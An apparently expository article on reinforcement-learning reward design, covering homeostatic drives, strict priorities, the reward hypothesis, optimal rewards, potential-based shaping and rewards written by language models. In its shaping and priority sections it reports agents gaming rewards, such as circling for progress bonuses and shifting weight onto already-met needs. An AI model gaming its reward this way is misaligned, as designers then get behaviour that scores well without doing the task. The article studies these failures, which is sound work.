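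A reward based on present needs can also teach an agent to prepare for future ones. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received alcohol injections after a distinctive cue. The alcohol made their body temperature drop, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this with an agent that could start warming itself when it saw the cue. Warming up early reduced the later temperature drop, so the agent learned to do it. The ore robot could similarly learn to head for shade before noon.

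However, the stability result doesn't guarantee survival. Suppose the robot's only need is charge, and it falls into the gully with a full battery. If the fall ends the training run, the robot's rewards stop, and its total is the same as if it had stayed at its set point forever. That total is higher than it would get by continuing to work, because its charge would have to drop at times. The designer would need to include damage in the drive or add a separate penalty for it.

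Keramati and Gutkin address how an agent can avoid fatal states without first experiencing them. They simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point and didn't know which direction was better. In a million steps, it never got more than 40 units away. Among 100,000 such agents, each taking 1,500 steps, the largest deviation was 61 units. Each step in the wrong direction brought an immediate punishment, and a long run of wrong steps was unlikely by chance. But this protection depends on danger increasing gradually, and the robot gets no small punishments to learn from as it approaches the edge of a gully.

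A second weakness is that an animal has to estimate what food or water will do for it before digestion has finished. Keramati and Gutkin propose that it calculates the reward from taste and other sensations in the mouth. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach, even though both routes satisfied their thirst equally well. The proposal also explains why animals seek saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories. The link between reward and stability holds only if the estimates are right on average. A robot whose gauge overstated the output of one charger could learn to prefer that charger while its battery ran down.

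The designer has to choose the formula's set points, exponents and units. Measuring temperature in half-degrees instead of degrees would double every temperature deviation, giving temperature more weight relative to charge. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution settled the set points and exponents for animals.

### Scoring outcomes against a goal

The robot's drive so far contains nothing about ore, so a robot trained on it alone would have no reason to mine. One remedy is to give ore a set point too, such as a daily quota. In *Where Does Value Come From?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) suggested that people and other animals similarly track their current and desired states and try to reduce the distance between them along several dimensions of value. Molinaro and Collins (2023) call such targets "cognitive setpoints" in their review *A goal-centric outlook on learning*. For example,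 a marathon runner's satisfaction with a finishing time depends on the time she was aiming for.

If people score outcomes this way, the same payoff should teach them different things depending on their goal. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, tested this idea on seven data sets. In their model, a person learns from a mixture of two rewards:

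reward = ω × (goal achieved) + (1 − ω) × (points received)

The first term is 1 if the person chose the best available option and 0 otherwise. The points are on the same scale, and ω is the weight on achieving the goal.

Their largest data set came from 800 people who had learned by trial and error which symbol in each of several pairs gave more points on average. One symbol gave 10 points a quarter of the time, an average of 2.5, but its partner averaged more. Another gave 1 point three-quarters of the time, an average of 0.75, and was the better of its pair. When people had to choose between these two symbols, they picked the one worth 2.5 only 42 per cent of the time. They seem to have learned partly which symbol had been a good choice in its pair, not just how many points each gave.

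A rival explanation, range adaptation, is that people rescale each reward according to where it falls between the lowest and highest in its group. It also predicts the mistake, so Molinaro and Collins designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. Fifty participants learned about two groups of three symbols, and in both groups the symbols gave about 14, 50 and 86 points. Participants saw each full group 20 times. They also saw the middle symbol of the first group 20 times with only the worst symbol from that group, and the middle symbol of the second group 20 times with only the best symbol from that group.

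Range adaptation gives both middle symbols a score of (50 − 14)/(86 − 14) = 0.5, so people should like them equally. Under the goal model, the first middle symbol should become more attractive because it was often the right choice. Suppose ω = 0.5 and 50 points count as 0.5. Choosing the middle symbol over the worst one then gives a reward of 0.75, while choosing it over the best one gives 0.25.

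In the test that followed, participants chose the first middle symbol over the other 76 per cent of the time. They estimated its value at about 56 points and the other's at 39, although both gave 50. The goal model best explained the choices of an estimated 83 per cent of participants, compared with 9 per cent for range adaptation. The preference appeared again in a replication with 55 people and in a control experiment that kept the unavailable symbols on the screen.

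The evidence for this model is good but not uniform. In an older data set of 60 people, range adaptation did slightly better, with 52 per cent of participants against this model's 45 per cent. Molinaro and Collins also assumed that the goal was to pick the best option on each trial, and did not vary it. Someone who only remembered how each payoff had ranked might behave in much the same way, and Molinaro and Collins leave a full comparison with such models to later work. Their review cites more direct evidence from an experiment that did vary the goal, in which people decided faster about high-value items when asked to choose the best and more slowly when asked to choose the worst.

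The mistake with the two symbols matters for machines too. If a robot stored only whether it had picked the best seam in sight, it might later pass up a rich seam that had been second best in its area and return to a poor one that had been the best in another. Success at a goal is useful feedback while the goal and the alternatives stay the same, but it is an unreliable measure of what an option is worth when they change.

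### Grouping experiences by goal

A goal also determines which differences between experiences matter. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024) defines a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences. It uses distributions because chance affects what follows from any policy. Two distributions belong to the same *telic state* (from the Greek for "end" or "purpose") if the agent finds them equally good for its goal.

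*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of a person walking to a park by one of six routes. If she cares only about reaching the park, all six belong to a single telic state. If she also wants coffee on the way, the same six routes split into those that pass her favourite café and those that don't.

To learn, the agent changes its policy to make experiences from a desired telic state more likely. The *telic distance* measures how far it has to go:

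R = min D_KL(P ‖ P_π)

Here P_π is the distribution of experiences that the current policy produces, P ranges over the distributions in the desired telic state, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The chance that a long sample of the agent's experience will look like the desired state falls exponentially as R grows, so the agent adjusts its policy to reduce R.

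Amir and colleagues applied the framework to rats that chose between two wells of sugar water. They compared the numbers of large and small drinks, short and long delays, and right and left choices in each rat's experience, then found the weights on these differences that gave the rat's actual behaviour the highest score. The weights on large drinks and short delays were significantly greater than those for simulated rats that chose at random. The method can therefore recover plausible preferences, but this is a weak test of telic states because a weighted count of drinks and delays is close to an ordinary reward, and the researchers didn't compare their account with a standard reward model.

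The grouping is also less helpful for some goals than for others. A robot that only has to reach the charger can treat all successful routes alike, but one that always prefers more ore has a great many telic states, one for every expected amount. In every case the grouping follows from the preference ordering, so the designer still has to decide how ore compares with safety.

### Putting one goal strictly first

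The obvious way to make safety a high-priority goal is to give it a large weight. Suppose the designer scores each plan by

1,000 × (probability of survival) + (units of ore)

With a weight of 1,000 on the probability of survival, a plan that reduces that probability by 0.001 loses 1 unit of score. If the plan also brings in 2 more units of ore, it still scores higher than the safer plan. Raising the weight to a million doesn't remove the problem, because 2 units of ore still outweigh a reduction of 0.000001. Whatever the weight, the extra ore will outweigh a small enough risk.

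Under strict priority, the robot would compare plans by survival first and consider ore only if survival was exactly equal. This is called a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties. The ranking is definite, but maximising the average of a single number cannot reproduce it in general.

The reason is *continuity*, one of the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires that for some probability *p*, the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise. Let A be surviving with 2 units of ore, B surviving with none and C being destroyed. With a weight of 1,000 on survival, the scores are 1,002, 1,000 and 0, and the robot is indifferent when *p* is 1,000/1,002, or about 0.998. It will accept almost a 0.2 per cent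 chance of destruction for 2 units of ore. With strict priority, it refuses the gamble at every *p* below 1 and prefers A when *p* equals 1. It is never indifferent, so strict priority violates continuity, though it satisfies the other standard axioms.

A large weight can still enforce a priority if the less important goal has a maximum value and the more important one changes in discrete steps. Suppose each trip yields at most 50 units of ore and either certainly destroys the robot or certainly doesn't. Any weight above 50 on the robot's survival then ranks every safe trip above every fatal one.

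*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses this principle to train search agents, programs that look up documents to answer questions. An answer gets between 0 and 1 for accuracy, and progress in finding useful documents adds at most 0.25. A completely correct answer therefore always scores higher than a completely wrong one, but accuracy doesn't strictly take priority when answers are partly correct. For example, an answer with 0.6 for accuracy and no search progress scores lower than one with 0.5 for accuracy and full search progress, which totals 0.75.

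Weights can also work when chance is involved, as long as the robot has only a finite number of plans, because there is then a smallest nonzero difference in survival probability between plans. If that difference is 0.0001 and no plan yields more than 50 units of ore, a weight above 500,000 on survival is enough. But the designer would have to know the difference in advance, and the robot would need very accurate estimates. With this weight, an error of 0.001 in its estimate of survival would change the score by more than 500, over ten times the largest possible haul of ore, so its choices would depend mostly on the errors.

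The designer may not want strict priority. A robot that puts survival strictly first will never leave the charger if leaving carries any additional risk. A more practical rule might be to collect as much ore as possible while keeping the risk of destruction to 1 per cent or less.

That rule can conflict with *independence*, another standard axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option shouldn't reverse a preference between them. Suppose plan A yields 1 unit of ore with no risk, and plan B yields 10 units on average with a 2 per cent risk. The robot must choose A, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss first decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays at the charger, where there is no risk and no ore. B's overall risk is now 1 per cent, which is allowed, and its average yield is 5 units, compared with 0.5 for A. The robot switches to B, although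 the coin toss doesn't change what happens when it goes out.

### What a single reward can express

Bowling and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify the exact conditions under which a preference ordering can be turned into a reward. They start from preferences over probability distributions of histories, which is also the definition of a goal that Amir and colleagues adopted for telic states. The reward they have in mind is a *Markov reward*, one that depends only on the latest step of experience. The preferences must satisfy five axioms:

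- Completeness: for any two distributions, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence, which the 1 per cent limit on risk can break.
- Continuity, which strict priority breaks.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

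The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee a utility, *u*, for each complete history. A designer could then define the reward at each step as the resulting change in utility, but that change might depend on everything that had happened before. The fifth axiom removes this dependence. With all five, there is a reward r(t) for each step *t* such that the utility of a history made up of *t* followed by *h* is

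u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the usual discounted sum, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms, and they give an efficient procedure for constructing it. The result still applies when the preferences belong to a designer who observes more than the agent does.

Gambles can express the fifth axiom without numbers, even though it compares the sizes of two differences. Suppose the robot will make either a good trip or a bad one, each with probability one half, and it must wait a minute before one of them. When γ is 1, the axiom requires the robot not to care which trip the wait comes before. If it would rather delay the bad trip, γ = 1 doesn't describe its preferences.

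Some ordinary tasks fail these conditions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. One example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state.

Suppose the robot travels back and forth between a ridge and a gully, and at each stop it can either dig or take a photograph. The designer wants it to do one of these on the ridge and the other in the gully, and doesn't mind which it does where. The robot's actions don't affect where it goes next, so the value of a policy is the discounted value of its action on the ridge plus the discounted value of its action in the gully. Let D₁ and P₁ be these values for digging and photographing on the ridge, and D₂ and P₂ the values for the gully. The two acceptable policies have values D₁ + P₂ and P₁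 + D₂, and the two unacceptable ones have values D₁ + D₂ and P₁ + P₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both be better than the unacceptable ones.

Bowling and colleagues show that this goal violates the fifth axiom, because whether digging in the gully is good depends on what the robot did on the ridge. Adding the robot's last action to the state fixes this, because the designer can then reward the robot for doing something different.

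The same remedy works for some attitudes to risk. Suppose the designer wants each trip to yield about the same amount of ore, and the first seam turns out to be rich or poor by chance. The robot should then take little from a second seam if the first was rich, and a lot if it was poor. It can do this if it keeps track of its haul, but not if it has no memory of the first seam, whatever its reward.

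Memory can greatly increase the number of states an agent must distinguish, though. A robot that must visit ten sites needs to distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of visited and unvisited sites, and more if the timing matters. Amir and colleagues predict that agents with telic states will learn such tasks faster, because they keep only the distinctions their goal requires. This is still a prediction, and working out which distinctions a goal requires may be most of the difficulty.

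Abel and colleagues also considered preferences about what an agent should do in a state it never reaches. No reward can distinguish between two policies that differ only in such a state, because they produce identical experiences. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a failure of reward, because they define goals only in terms of what actually happens. That seems reasonable for a robot in a fixed environment, but a designer may care what the robot would do in a flood even if none occurs during training.

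These theorems help someone who already has preferences. Completeness alone requires the designer to compare every possible combination of ore, heat, charge and risk. A designer who can't say whether 20 units of ore are worth a 1 per cent risk doesn't yet have the ranking the construction needs.

### Whether one number is enough

Silver and colleagues proposed that reward is enough for intelligence, and by reward they meant a single number. To show this, *Scalar reward is not enough*, by Vamplew and colleagues, quotes their claim that one number can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Silver and colleagues treat learning with several objectives as a solution for special cases and prefer the more general method of maximising one cumulative reward, a preference that the paper disputes.

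The mathematics supports part of their objection. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a reward consisting of several numbers can pick out any set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that always take the same action in the same state. In the digging and photographing task, for example, the robot receives one number that counts digs and another that counts photographs, and the designer accepts any policy that produces at least one of each per round trip. Of the four policies, only the two mixed ones pass, without any need for memory.

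Bowling and colleagues reply that any goal that needs this extra power must violate at least one of their axioms. They discuss a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If its designers' preferences satisfy the axioms, then a single reward exists that captures them, however complicated the trade-offs and even if the right weights are hard to find.

This reply is stronger for some axioms than for others. Circular preferences are clearly harmful, because an agent that has them may keep exchanging one outcome for another and end up where it started. Giving up continuity is much less harmful. An agent that puts survival strictly first may be overcautious, but its preferences are still consistent. Giving up completeness is also defensible when a designer has no view about how two goals compare, although the agent will still have to do something. So Bowling and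 colleagues don't prove that every sensible goal reduces to one number.

Even when the objectives can be combined into a single number, it can be useful to keep them separate. A robot that has learned only a combined value for each route has no record of how much of that value came from ore. If the designer later decides that ore matters half as much, the robot has to relearn the values from new rewards. With separate estimates for ore, charge and heat, it could recombine them immediately, although the estimates would still describe the results of its old policy.

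However, an agent with separate objectives can still game its priorities. In *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning Based Cognitive Modeling*, Yang (2024) weights how fully each need is met and adds up the results. The agent learns to choose both its actions and the weights to maximise this total. Suppose the robot's need for ore is 0.9 satisfied, its need for charge is only 0.1 satisfied, and the weights must add up to 1. Equal weights give a reward of 0.5, but putting all the weight on ore gives 0.9. The robot gains by giving the most weight to the need that is already best met, whereas a hungry animal prioritises the need that is unmet. Yang reports good results against standard algorithms on VIZDoom, a video-game test platform, but a robot with a battery would need some restriction on how it sets its weights.

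### Ranking self-maintenance above curiosity

Al-Husaini and Rolf (2022), in *Getting Priorities Right*, tested a compromise between a weighted sum and strict priority. Their agent moved around a grid in which some squares restored its energy or physical health and others damaged them. It also received a curiosity reward for visiting squares it had rarely seen. Al-Husaini and Rolf compared a weighted sum of all these rewards with a method that estimates a separate value, Vₖ, for each objective and combines them as

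U = −Σ exp(−(Vₖ − cₖ))

The constant cₖ sets the priority of objective *k*. The values used were 5 for energy and health and 0 for curiosity, so curiosity becomes equally important only once the agent expects a return about 5 higher on each of the others.

When the energy and curiosity values are both 0, a small gain in energy counts e⁵, or about 148, times as much as an equal gain in curiosity. When the energy value reaches 5, the two gains count equally, and at 7 the gain in curiosity counts about 7 times as much. The weights change with the agent's prospects, much as the reward for charge changes with the deficit in Keramati and Gutkin's theory.

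The formula also limits how much curiosity can contribute to U, since raising its value from 0 to infinity adds only 1. When the energy value is 0, a fall of 0.007 lowers U by more than 1, so no amount of novelty can make up for it. When the energy value is 10, the agent would give up as much as 5 units for enough novelty. The method therefore protects an energy value of roughly 5 and allows trade-offs above it.

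Al-Husaini and Rolf ran each agent ten times for 100,000 steps on a 7-by-7 grid and a 7-by-20 grid. In some runs they combined energy and health into a single objective. They measured how often the total reward for each objective was significantly negative.

| Grid and objective | Weighted sum, % of steps | Priority method, % of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Small, energy and health combined | 43.8 | 1.1 |
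| Small, energy | 96.5 | 1.7 |
| Small, health | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| Large, energy and health combined | 91.4 | 2.2 |
| Large, energy | 96.8 | 9.9 |
| Large, health | 57.5 | 2.2 |

The priority method achieved this while still exploring beyond the starting area. Each grid had three especially rewarding squares outside that area, and on the small grid the priority method found them faster and more consistently than the weighted sum did. On the large grid, the two methods explored about equally well.

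The differences are large, but they don't show that every weighted sum would do so badly. Al-Husaini and Rolf set the size of the curiosity reward by hand and didn't report results for a range of weights. With a smaller weight on curiosity, the agent might have protected its energy much better but perhaps explored somewhat less. They also acknowledge that they tested few priority constants and only one kind of curiosity.

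The formula has a further problem for an agent that could die. It uses the expected return for each objective, so it gives the same score to a plan that always returns 5 units of energy and one that returns 15 half the time and −5 the other half. The second plan could leave the robot with a flat battery on about half its trips. Keramati and Gutkin's squared drive avoids this problem because it depends on the robot's actual charge at each moment and weights large deficits more heavily than small ones before any averaging.

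## Designing a reward that serves a goal

Keramati and Gutkin write the goal into the reward through set points and exponents, and Al-Husaini and Rolf do it through priority constants. A designer can instead train an agent on each candidate reward, measure how well each agent achieves the goal, and keep the reward whose agent does best, even if that reward looks quite unlike the goal.

### Choosing a reward by its results

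Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call this the *optimal reward problem*. They start with a *fitness function*, F, which gives one score to an agent's whole lifetime. For an animal, fitness could be the number of its offspring, and for the ore robot, the amount of ore it delivers before it wears out. The agent learns from a separate reward, r, and the best reward is

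r* = arg max E[F(h)], with r in 𝓡, M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩

To evaluate a reward r, the designer draws an environment M at random from a distribution P and lets the agent A spend a lifetime in it, learning from r. That lifetime has a history h, with fitness F(h). The designer averages the fitness over many environments, does the same for every reward in the set 𝓡, and keeps the reward with the highest average.

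A good reward reflects what an agent's possible environments have in common, and the agent then learns values specific to the environment it is in. If every mining site gets hot at noon, a reward for staying cool can help a robot at all of them. The charger's location differs from site to site, so the robot has to learn it.

The obvious candidate is the *fitness-based reward*, which gives the agent reward as it gains fitness, such as 1 for each unit of ore delivered. If 𝓡 includes this reward, r* does at least as well on average, by definition. Whether any other reward does better depends on the agent and the environments.

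Singh and colleagues tested this with a simulated animal on a 6-by-6 grid. Two of the four corners held boxes, and their locations changed between lifetimes but not within one. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the animal ate it on the step after opening the box. Each meal added 1 to fitness. In one condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the animal's 20,000 steps.

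The researchers evaluated 54,000 rewards, which could depend on hunger and the state of the boxes but not on location. In the condition with delayed food, the best reward gave 0.5 or 0.3 after a meal, −0.01 when the animal was hungry and had just opened a box, and −0.05 for most other hungry states. Opening a box was therefore better than doing nothing, even while the boxes were empty. The animal spent the first half of its life running between the boxes, so it already knew the way when food appeared.

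The best fitness-based reward gave 0.5 after a meal and −0.01 at every other step. An animal trained on this reward mostly waited beside one box until it closed again, which got the animal less food than alternating between the two boxes. Some other rewards made the animal open boxes even more often, but it then neglected to eat.

In a second experiment, the animal looked for worms in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the animal ate it, another appeared at the end of one of the other two. The animal could see a worm only when standing on its square, and its world model kept no record of which corridors it had just checked. The reward was

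r = β₁ × (just ate) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the animal last took the same action in the same situation. An action repeated immediately earns nothing from the second term, and one last taken ten steps ago earns 0.9β₂. The results are averages over 200 sampled environments.

| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
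| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The fitness-based reward did far worse than no reward at all. After finding a worm in a corridor, the animal expected another in the same place and got stuck there. The second term made it move on. The size of the effect is convincing, but Singh and colleagues included that term because they expected exploration to help, so their search found good weights for a term they had already chosen.

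### Why the best reward depends on the learner

The animal's poor memory caused its trouble, so the designer could have improved the memory instead. Sorg compared the two remedies in the same grid in *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011). With the best reward he found, the forgetful agent ate a worm about every 13 steps. An agent that kept track of the corridors it had checked ate one about every 9 steps. The designed reward recovered much, but not all, of the performance lost to poor memory.

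Sorg argues that reward design generally serves to compensate for an agent's limitations. An agent with too little time, memory or foresight to find the best policy for the designer's own score may do better on that score when it pursues a different reward. An agent that could always find the best policy would gain nothing from the change.

His clearest example is a grid with an endless supply of worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Eating worms is easy to learn, but to catch a fish the agent must pick up a worm, carry it past barriers without eating it, and use it as bait. Learning this takes about 12,000 steps.

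Sorg searched for the best reward for lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly rewarded eating worms and strongly penalised eating fish, the reverse of the designer's preference. The agent had time to learn to fish, but not to make up afterwards for the worms it would have missed. From 26,000 steps, the best reward favoured fish and heavily penalised eating worms, which kept the agent from eating its bait.

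For comparison, Sorg trained agents on the designer's own values plus a constant, choosing the best constant for each lifetime. The constant doesn't change the designer's preferences, but it affects how the agent explores at first. These agents didn't switch to fish until their lifetimes reached 40,000 steps. The best lifetime at which to switch also depended on how often the agent acted at random, because random actions made it more likely to eat the bait on the way.

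A reward that suits one learner can therefore hold back a better learner. Sorg's best reward for a lifetime of 25,000 steps kept the agent eating worms at a steady 0.04 per step. An agent with the reward for 26,000 steps overtook it by the end of its longer life. If the maker of the ore robot doubles its battery life or memory, she may have to redesign the reward.

In another experiment, Sorg varied how far ahead the agent could plan. The agent could see the worm this time, but from some squares it had to look eight steps ahead to find a plan that reached the worm. With no planning, the agent moved at random whatever the reward. With eight or more steps of planning, a reward given only for eating was optimal. A designed reward helped only when the agent planned between one and seven steps ahead, and it sometimes made up for two missing steps of planning.

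Some designed rewards also work in new environments where the agent has the same weakness. Sorg tested an agent in a grid with a dark room where it couldn't tell two squares apart. When rewarded only for eating, the agent repeatedly entered the room and came out on the same side, and it averaged 0.014 worms per step. The best reward Sorg found also penalised places where the agent's predictions had recently been poor. With this reward, the agent took a longer route around the room and averaged 0.090. When Sorg used the same reward in a grid where a fan blew the agent backwards, the agent averaged 0.078, compared with 0.034 when rewarded only for eating.

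Evolution may have compensated for similar weaknesses in people. Sorg cites Samuelson and Swinkels, who suggest that people fear even snakes they know to be harmless because humans are bad at telling snakes apart and a mistake can be fatal.

None of this relieves the designer of writing F. Sorg assumes that designers know their own preferences, and he gives an example of how they might not. A designer rewards a self-driving car for arriving and penalises it for crashing, then finds it driving on the hard shoulder, because she never thought to rule that out. The same omission in F would lead the search to favour rewards that produce shoulder-driving. (Inverse reward design, by contrast, treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer meant.)

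### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

A designer who is happy with her reward may still want to help the robot learn faster. On the route from the ridge to the charger, the robot gets no reward until the last stop, so at first it can't tell which way to go. The designer can add intermediate rewards for progress, which is called shaping, but the robot may then pursue those rewards instead of the charger.

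*Potential-based shaping* avoids this. The designer gives each state a number, Φ(s), called its potential, and whenever the robot moves from s to s′ it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trip, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

As in Gershman's sum of prediction errors, neighbouring terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀) if the potentials are bounded and, in episodes that end, the final state has a potential of zero. Every policy's return from s₀ then changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. As Sorg recounts, Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that this form is necessary as well as sufficient, because a bonus of any other form changes the best policy in at least some environments.

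For the ore robot, let Φ be minus the number of moves to the charger, which gives −2 for the ridge, −1 for the slope and 0 for the charger. With γ = 0.9, moving from the ridge to the slope earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, and moving from the slope to the charger earns 0 + 1 = 1. The discounted total is 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. If the robot stops at the ore seam, which is also two moves from the charger, the three moves earn 0.2, 1.1 and 1, for a discounted total of 0.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 2. Both trips gain 2, so the choice between them still depends on whether the ore's reward is above 0.09.

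A simpler bonus would be 0.5 for every move towards the charger and nothing for a move away. The direct trip now returns 0.5 + 0.45 in bonuses and 0.81 for the charger, a total of 1.76. But the robot can also drive from the ridge to the slope and back for ever. It then collects 0.5 on every second move, for a return of 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.6, so the best policy is never to recharge.

Under potential-based shaping, the robot gets 1.1 on the way down the same loop and −0.8 on the way back. If it repeats the loop forever, the discounted total is 2, the same extra reward it gets for going straight to the charger. Looping therefore has no advantage, and the robot misses the charger's own reward of 0.81.

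Making the simple bonus smaller helps, but the safe size depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, looping gives the higher return when the bonus is above about 0.24, and with γ = 0.99, when it is above about 0.02. Real programs have fallen into such loops. Sorg describes a simulated bicycle, trained by Randløv and Alstrøm, that went in circles when it earned a bonus for riding towards its destination but no penalty for riding away. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent that earned 0.02 for each step forward, walked in circles and completed its task only about 5 per cent of the time.

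Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward, D(before) − D(after), resembles a shaping bonus with Φ = −D, but a true shaping bonus would be D(before) − γD(after). Those bonuses would add up to the starting drive whatever the robot did, so they would give it no reason to recharge. The homeostatic reward leaves out the γ, so its total depends on later drives.

The best possible potential is the true value function, though a designer who already knew it would have little need to train the robot. With this potential, moving from the ridge to the slope earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, while moving to a worthless gully earns −0.81, so the robot can choose correctly by looking one step ahead. The shaped reward, r + γV(s′) − V(s), is the same expression as the prediction error.

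Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for agents that learn value estimates step by step, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the estimates at Φ instead of zero. As the agent learns, it corrects these starting values, and the guidance fades. Singh and colleagues argue that this makes shaping a poor substitute for an optimal reward. In the experiment with delayed food, the agent's interest in boxes would have to last through 10,000 steps without a meal. In the worm experiment, the best policy for the fitness-based reward under the agent's faulty model was to stay stuck, and a bonus that leaves that policy unchanged can't get the agent moving.

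Shaping suits a learner that would eventually find the right policy, but slowly. If the learner can't find that policy at all, it needs a reward that changes its objective, and the designer then gives up the guarantee that the best policy under the new reward is also best for the original goal.

### Evolved and learned rewards

Trying every reward in a set works only when there are few numbers to choose. Niekum and colleagues (2010) applied genetic programming to the optimal reward problem, treating each reward as a small formula. The method trains agents on a population of formulas, discards those that produce low fitness, and makes new candidates by altering and recombining the rest. It can therefore find a form of reward that the designer hadn't thought of, although the designer still chooses the quantities that the formulas can use.

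Sorg developed a method that needs only one lifetime. As the agent acts, his algorithm estimates how a small change in each of the reward's weights would affect the designer's score, then shifts the weights to raise that score. The computation it needs per step is proportional to the agent's own. In several environments, agents that adjusted their rewards this way did better than agents that used the designer's score as their reward.

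Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, replaced the formula with a neural network that calculates the reward from the agent's history. They trained the network across many simulated lifetimes to increase the task reward the agent collected over each whole lifetime. The learned rewards encouraged useful exploration. They could also teach an agent that used a different learning algorithm, even though Sorg's results show that the best reward can depend on the learner.

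All these methods need many trials, or one long one, in which failure does little harm. A company with a single ore robot could hardly let it fall into gullies repeatedly to find out which reward prevents falls. It would have to search in a simulator, and the result would depend on how well the simulator matched the site.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can suggest a plausible reward without any trials, because its training text covers keys, doors and robot arms. The usual procedure follows Eureka, a system published in 2024. The model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as code. The system trains an agent with each one and gives the model the results, and the model writes improved versions.

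This is the optimal reward problem with a language model proposing the candidate rewards. A person still has to supply the fitness function, usually a task score such as running speed or success rate. Some studies also train an agent directly on this score for comparison, as *RF-Agent* (2026) does.

In *R²E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several such systems on six simulated robot tasks, using the same language model for every system. Their own system keeps the five best rewards found so far and has the model generate 16 new ones in each round. Some try new ideas, some make a good reward more stable, and some combine two good rewards. RF-Agent instead searches a tree of possible revisions.

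On their scale, an agent rewarded only for completing the task scores 0, and an agent trained on the reward written by the benchmark's designers scores 1. The last column below is recalculated from their results, leaving out a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet.

| System | Average over six tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
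| R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

Most of the apparent gain comes from the cabinet task. The human-written reward scored 0.12 there and R²E scored 1.00, so R²E's result counts as about eight times human performance. On the other five tasks, the model-written rewards outperformed the human ones by about 13 to 36 per cent on average. That is still a useful improvement, though Chang and colleagues were testing their own system, and the human rewards may not have been the best that experts could write.

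Wang and colleagues studied when such rewards fail. They gave a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, one attempt to write a reward for each of 13 environments. In a second condition, the model could revise its reward up to three times after short training runs, with automatic warnings about likely faults. The table gives the success rate in four grid worlds, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No added reward | One attempt | Revised | Human-written |
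|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key, open a door (DoorKey) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Find a key along a corridor (KeyCorridor) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Cross a gap in lava (LavaGap) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Find a goal among four rooms (FourRooms) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The added rewards helped most where the task had clear stages, such as picking up the key and opening the door. In the lava and four-room tasks, agents did better with no added reward. The averages for a single attempt also hide large differences. On DoorKey, nearly all the variation came from which reward the model wrote rather than from chance during training. Some rewards worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all.

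It is less clear that the model benefited from the diagnosis of its mistakes. When Wang and colleagues gave it only the success rate and average reward and asked it to improve the reward function, success was 68.6 per cent on DoorKey and 11.5 per cent on KeyCorridor. When they added a fixed list of common faults but no diagnosis of the particular function, success rose to 87.6 and 70.7 per cent. The differences between this version and the full method were too uncertain to count as real effects. In a stricter test, three language models received the same instructions with and without the chance to revise, and none of the six comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Much of the gain seems to come from warning the model about common faults.

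Human feedback made a larger difference in a racing game. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) reports that model-written rewards produced agents that could compete with GT Sophy, a leading racing program, and sometimes beat it. All ten agents trained with human feedback met the requirements for a valid result, compared with three of ten trained without it. Agents trained without feedback tended to spend too much time in collisions or off the track.

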